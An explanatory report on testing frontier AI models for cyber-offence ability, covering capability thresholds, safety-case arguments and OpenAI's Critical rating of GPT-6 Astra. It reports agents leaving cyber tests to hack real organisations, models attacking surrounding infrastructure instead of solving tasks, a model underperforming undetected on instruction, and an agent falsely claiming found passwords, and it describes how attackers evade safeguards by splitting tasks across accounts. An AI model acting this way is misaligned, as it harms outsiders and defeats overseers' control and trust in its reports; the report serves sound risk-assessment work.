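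A connection to outside systems can also put people at risk who have nothing to do with the test. In 2026, agents in cyber tests by several organisations, including AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic, acted on real systems outside the tests. Clearer instructions might have helped in AISI's case, but the security technologist Bruce Schneier told Inside AI Policy that better wording can't prevent this in general, because the models don't understand enough of the context.

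CAISI runs its coding tests entirely offline, while its cyber tests let agents install software and visit a list of approved websites. Limiting agents to this list protects outsiders much better than open access does, but someone has to predict which sites an agent will legitimately need. If the list is too short, the score will underestimate what an attacker could do with the same model.

The answers to private tasks aren't online, so internet access does little to threaten the score, but an agent with access can still interfere with a stranger's computer. AISI ran Zero Energy offline even though the answer existed only inside the simulated network, so the isolation did more to protect outsiders than to protect the result. An evaluator could recover some of the realism lost by working offline by putting saved copies of common tools and manuals inside the network, and could measure their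 effect by running the same model with and without them.

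## From test results to a judgement of risk

A developer with a trustworthy score still has to decide whether the model is safe to release. Most large developers have made part of this decision in advance by publishing capability thresholds. They have committed to assess a model further, strengthen its safeguards or hold it back if it reaches one of these thresholds.

### What would count as crossing a threshold

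The Frontier Model Forum has collected its members' cyber thresholds. The companies don't name a score that would show a model has reached a threshold, so the last column below gives examples of evidence that would probably be enough.

| Threshold | Definition, shortened | Evidence that would probably be enough |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | An agent repeatedly takes over a simulated company network that has ordinary defences |
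| OpenAI, Critical | Without human help, the model develops working zero-day exploits of all severity levels for many hardened, critical systems; or, given only a broad goal, it devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets | An agent breaks into the current versions of several leading browsers and operating systems by itself |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | A trial shows large uplift on a damaging attack, and there is good reason to think many people would attempt it |
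| Anthropic, Cyber operations | The model significantly enhances or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by finding new chains of zero-day exploits or running large intrusions that are hard to detect | An agent takes over a defended network before its security team notices |

Google DeepMind's threshold is the hardest to test because it depends on expected harm. Expected harm depends on how many people carry out attacks and which targets they choose, and no test of the model can measure either.

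Small differences in how thresholds are worded can change the verdict. Meta's first threshold is the automated takeover of a company-sized network that follows best practice, for example by being fully patched. The two Astra models took over Zero Energy in every completed run, but its updates were at least ten weeks old and Credential Guard was off. An evaluator could reasonably say that the models hadn't crossed Meta's threshold, but would almost certainly say that they had crossed OpenAI's High threshold. The Forum acknowledges that companies haven't agreed on what counts as "significant" uplift or state-of-the-art security. It also notes that most thresholds concern unskilled attackers, although skilled and well-funded groups could do the most harm.

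Companies can show that their general-purpose models comply with the European Union's AI Act by following a code of practice published in July 2025. The code lists cyber offence among four risks that developers of the most powerful models must always assess. It describes the risk as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including by making them much easier for malicious people to carry out. But developers define their own measurable risk levels, so the code doesn't set a threshold score.

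### The inability argument

Until recently, developers mostly justified a release by arguing that the model wasn't capable of doing much harm. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out this reasoning as a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. Nuclear power and aviation have long used safety cases. In simplified form, the argument is:

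1. The developer has identified the attacks that matter, including the easiest ones that could do unacceptable harm.
2. The test tasks represent those attacks well enough that a model that fails the tasks can't help much with the attacks.
3. The evaluators got as much out of the model as the attackers in question could.
4. The model scored below the threshold on the tasks.
5. So the model doesn't pose an unacceptable cyber risk.

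The main example is a person with technical training but little security experience who wants to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model can't raise this person to the level of a security apprentice. To do so, it tests the model on two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. Ideally, it sets the pass mark by watching non-experts and apprentices attempt the same challenges with only a search engine.

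#### Where the argument breaks

The number of attack routes weakens the first premise. Goemans and colleagues reason that a model that can't enable the easiest harmful attacks is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This assumes that attacks that are harder for people are generally harder for models too. GPT-6 Astra scored full marks on Irregular's short exploitation tasks and about half marks on evasion, so a developer who had tested only evasion would have badly underestimated the model.

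For attacks nobody has thought of yet, the template relies on monitoring after release and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues point out that the harm could happen before anyone notices, and that a company has strong reasons not to withdraw a product. If the model's weights are public, the company can't withdraw the model.

Commercial pressure could undermine the second premise, because a developer that wants to release its model could choose tasks the model does badly on. Separate scores for finding and exploiting flaws also may not show what a model can achieve by combining the two skills.

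Weak elicitation undermines the third premise. A larger token budget can raise a model's time horizon from 40 minutes to several hours, and an intelligence service could train the model on a private collection of vulnerabilities that the evaluators have never seen. A model might also deliberately underperform, though Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for the models of 2024. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform undetected when testers instructed it to, but this isn't evidence that it would do so on its own. The template's remedy for imperfect elicitation is a threshold low enough to leave a margin for error.

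Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers could attach probabilities to the claims. If a developer is 90% confident in each of the first three premises, and they are independent, there is a 73% chance that all three are true. The risk could still be low if one is false, so the developer should be at least 73% confident that the risk is low. That wouldn't be very reassuring for a model that could help someone attack a power grid.

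#### What developers argue once a model passes

The fourth premise is now false for the best models on most of the tasks the template's designers had in mind. Goemans and colleagues mention two other arguments a developer could use. The control argument is that safeguards prevent the harm even though the model is capable of it. The trustworthiness argument is that the model consistently behaves well even when it could do harm.

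OpenAI makes both arguments for Astra. Its control argument relies on refusals, classifiers, account monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced cyber abilities. Part of its trustworthiness argument comes from an incident in July 2026, when agents attempting the ExploitGym benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks in a simulation where they could attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. OpenAI cautions that a model that doesn't fail its alignment tests may still be unreliable elsewhere, partly because models can sometimes tell they are being tested.

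The control argument also has a coverage problem. It fails if the evaluators overlook one way around the safeguards, just as an inability argument fails if they overlook one dangerous attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that a user could split an attack into steps that each look permissible and spread them across several accounts. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can watch for such patterns and close the accounts, so it may still be able to stop attacks that exploit a weakness it overlooked at launch.

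### Why OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical

OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold, about seven months after releasing the first model it treated as High. OpenAI's older capture-the-flag and CVE-Bench tests could not help it make this judgement because models already scored near the maximum on them.

Astra also got full marks on ExploitBench, the benchmark of flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. But OpenAI suspected that some of the answers were in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was supposed to use, then recalled a different known flaw and used that one to run its own code.

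The company therefore built a newer version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra managed to run its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found two zero-days, which it couldn't have memorised, and used them in its exploits. This is strong evidence of skill, but it concerns one component of one browser, and Astra started with a description of each known flaw. The published results also come from a version of Astra for approved security work, which has looser restrictions than the one ordinary users get.

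#### The tests on a browser and an operating system

The tests supervised by OpenAI's security experts were closer to the definition of Critical. The experts watched for dangerous behaviour and checked the results, but they weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra received a goal, the target's source code and some standard tools. It had web access and could run up to 64 helper agents.

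One target was a widely used browser. After 29 hours, Astra had found several previously unknown vulnerabilities and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then realised that the version under test lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. The adapted attack ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web page.

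The other target was the core of an operating system in a hardened configuration. Within 12 hours, Astra had an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. OpenAI's announcement describes an exploit that combined several flaws, but according to the system card, published two days later, the finished exploit used one. Either would be a serious break-in. Outsiders can't check which account is correct because OpenAI is withholding the details while the makers fix the flaws.

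#### How well the evidence fits the definition

These are hardened systems that a great many people depend on, and Astra developed zero-day exploits for both with very little help, although the experts did notice that the first browser attack had been too easy and had the model continue. The evidence supports the word "many" in the definition least, because OpenAI says it ran several tests of this kind but describes only two successes and doesn't say how many attempts failed.

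Another internal test, Sandbox Bench, better shows how success varies. It has 22 challenges involving software similar to some that OpenAI uses internally, and all but one rely on zero-days. Astra solved 10 and Sol solved 1. Astra succeeded against four of five runtimes (software that runs other programs), but only five of fourteen file readers and one of three programs that control outgoing internet traffic. So Astra can break a range of real software, but its success depends heavily on the type of software.

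OpenAI's decision to apply the Critical rating still looks right. If the rating is too high, OpenAI loses some time and revenue and inconveniences legitimate security researchers. If it were too low, OpenAI might have relied on safeguards designed for a weaker model when releasing one that can break into browsers. A frightening rating can also be good publicity, but this one led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards.

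### Whether Irregular's results contradict OpenAI's

Irregular found that Astra made no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but OpenAI had success against a hardened browser and operating system. As with Zero Energy, both results can be true, because "hardened" has no fixed meaning and Irregular was describing only the targets in its own suite.

Irregular's result also rests on few challenges at the top of the scale. There were seven Elite challenges, according to OpenAI's system card. A model with a 20% chance of solving each one would fail all seven about 21% of the time (0.8⁷). Even a true success rate of 35% is compatible with seven failures at the usual 95% confidence level.

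The amount of effort may have differed too. OpenAI let Astra work on the browser for 41 hours, with web access and dozens of helpers. Irregular ran its tests offline and hasn't published a comparable time limit. Irregular's browser challenge had the content sandbox turned off, so it doesn't help with the comparison.

The findings would conflict if Irregular had given Astra the same browser, settings and budget and Astra had failed repeatedly. Irregular's actual result is a reason to doubt that Astra can break into *many* hardened systems, but not that it can break into some. An attacker who needs to get through one particular hardened product might well fail with Astra, while one who can settle for any of several popular products has a much better chance.

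### What separates a range from a real organisation

A model that can take over a simulated network still faces several obstacles in a real attack. Mathur quotes AISI's list: the attacker has to gain initial access, avoid detection, outpace any security team that responds, and get past the model's safeguards. Zero Energy tested almost none of these. A browser exploit like the one in OpenAI's test could provide a way in, but only if an employee opens the malicious page.

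Suppose a model takes over a range in every run, but has only a 20% chance of getting into a typical company's network and, once inside, a 40% chance of taking it over before someone stops it. Its overall chance of success is 8%. The perfect test score would greatly overstate the model's chance of success against any one company, but an attacker who tried 1,000 such companies would still take over about 80 of their networks.

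Safeguards fit less neatly into this multiplication because an attacker who finds a way past them can use it against all 1,000 companies until the developer notices.

### Caution and warning from the NCSC

In his comments on Zero Energy for the NCSC in December 2026, Peter Haigh warned against reading too much into the result but thought the newest models could perhaps already break into some British companies. The 8% example shows that both can be true, because a considerable number of companies can be in danger even when most attacks fail.

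Help Net Security reports that Haigh told organisations to treat any analysis of their cyber risks from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He said they should assume an intruder may already be inside any internet-exposed system that nobody can scan, patch or monitor. He also recommended disconnecting whatever doesn't need the internet and rehearsing the response to an attack. Haigh acknowledged that only the urgency of this advice was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

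#### The case that the results overstate the danger

Sceptics can object to nearly every condition of the Zero Energy test, from the disabled safeguards to the missing security team, and can add that defenders have AI too. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* describes an automated defender that closed connections and changed rules during an attack, which reduced the attackers' success rate to between 0% and 55%, depending on the configuration. The company dismisses Anthropic's claims about Mythos, but it sells competing security products, and a 55% success rate is still high. According to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*, the NCSC's Paul Chichester says that AI is helping the British government find vulnerabilities that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find.

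These are good reasons not to treat success on a range as success against a well-run company. They are much less reassuring about an organisation that runs old software and has nobody watching its network at night. Haigh thinks many real networks may be less secure than Zero Energy, so the test was probably easier than attacking the best-defended companies and harder than attacking the worst-defended ones.

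### What attackers have done with AI

Real attacks provide a partial check on the tests. In 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. Later that year, it reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the same tool against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work in the second campaign, while people chose the targets and made the main decisions. The AI sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work.

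No model available at the time could complete The Last Ones. A developer who concluded from this that its model was incapable would have underestimated what attackers could achieve with it. Attackers could correct the agent when it went wrong, and could give up on a difficult target and try another. An agent working alone on a single range has no one to correct it and no other target to try.

The attacks of 2026 were more disruptive. The low-skilled attacker used coding agents to break into at least 14 companies, and Google disrupted what Expert Insights calls the first campaign to use a zero-day exploit developed by AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş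 siber testini beş saatte* identifies the department as Work and Pensions, and reports that millions of benefit claimants still couldn't use many of its online services on the fifth day. The government hadn't said who was responsible.

These cases confirm that AI can contribute to serious harm, but "AI-assisted" can mean anything from writing a convincing email to running the whole intrusion. The reports on the three government attacks don't show how much the AI did, so they can't show whether a range score would have predicted the damage. The public record is also incomplete, because victims may not know that an attacker used AI or may not want to disclose the attack.

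The clearest examples of models breaking into real organisations without a person directing the attack came from tests that went wrong in July 2026. UKTN's *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI and Anthropic left their test conditions and hacked several organisations. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, called the events a "serious reminder" of the risks. The developers didn't intend to attack anyone, but the events show that some real defences don't stop a current model. OpenAI says, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face attack.

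### Putting numbers on the risk

A quantitative risk model combines estimates of the things that a capability test leaves out. A simple one is

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose 50 criminal groups each attack 20 companies a year, succeed 2% of the time and cause £500,000 of damage per success. They would carry out 20 successful attacks a year and cause £10 million of damage. Now suppose that AI attracts ten more groups, lets each group attack 50 companies a year and raises the success rate to 3%. There would be 90 successful attacks, causing £45 million of damage. The damage is 4.5 times as high even though the success rate is only 1.5 times as high, mostly because each group can attack more companies.

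The inputs are hard to estimate. If each of the four numbers could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are independent, the total could be wrong by a factor of about four, giving a range of £11 million to £180 million. If all four errors were in the same direction, the total would be off by a factor of 16.

In 2025, the French non-profit SaferAI and its collaborators published nine more detailed risk models. They divide attacks into steps based on ATT&CK and use experts' judgements to estimate how a given benchmark score would change the number of attackers, the success rate and the damage. One of the benchmarks they use, Cybench, is now saturated, so a risk model that depends on it can't distinguish Astra from a considerably weaker system.

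Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative threshold for their safety case because they thought a numerical one would suggest a precision that nobody could achieve. The Frontier Model Forum considers risk thresholds the most direct measure but among the hardest to apply. A rough model can still show which uncertainty matters most. In the example above, a developer would learn more from finding out how many extra attacks AI makes possible than from measuring the success rate to another decimal place.

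### How soon open-weight models catch up

A control argument works only while attackers can't get the same abilities from a model without safeguards. In July 2026, AISI estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the earlier closed model that each leading open-weight model matched on AISI's tests. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on narrow tasks and almost seven months behind on The Last Ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks. AISI puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

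AISI thinks its tests slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it didn't tune its set-up for them. But the estimate depends on very few models. The models that the open-weight ones matched also came out before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought a jump in ability. AISI warns that the result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. If the lag stays the same, an open-weight model would match it between early January and early April 2027. Haigh uses a slightly shorter lag of 4 to 6 months and expects comparable open-weight models in 2027. Either estimate could prove too early if Astra's abilities are unusually hard to reproduce, or if the leading open-weight developers decide not to publish the weights of their strongest models. An organisation that needs a year to replace its old internet-facing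 systems probably can't count on finishing before a comparable open-weight model is available.
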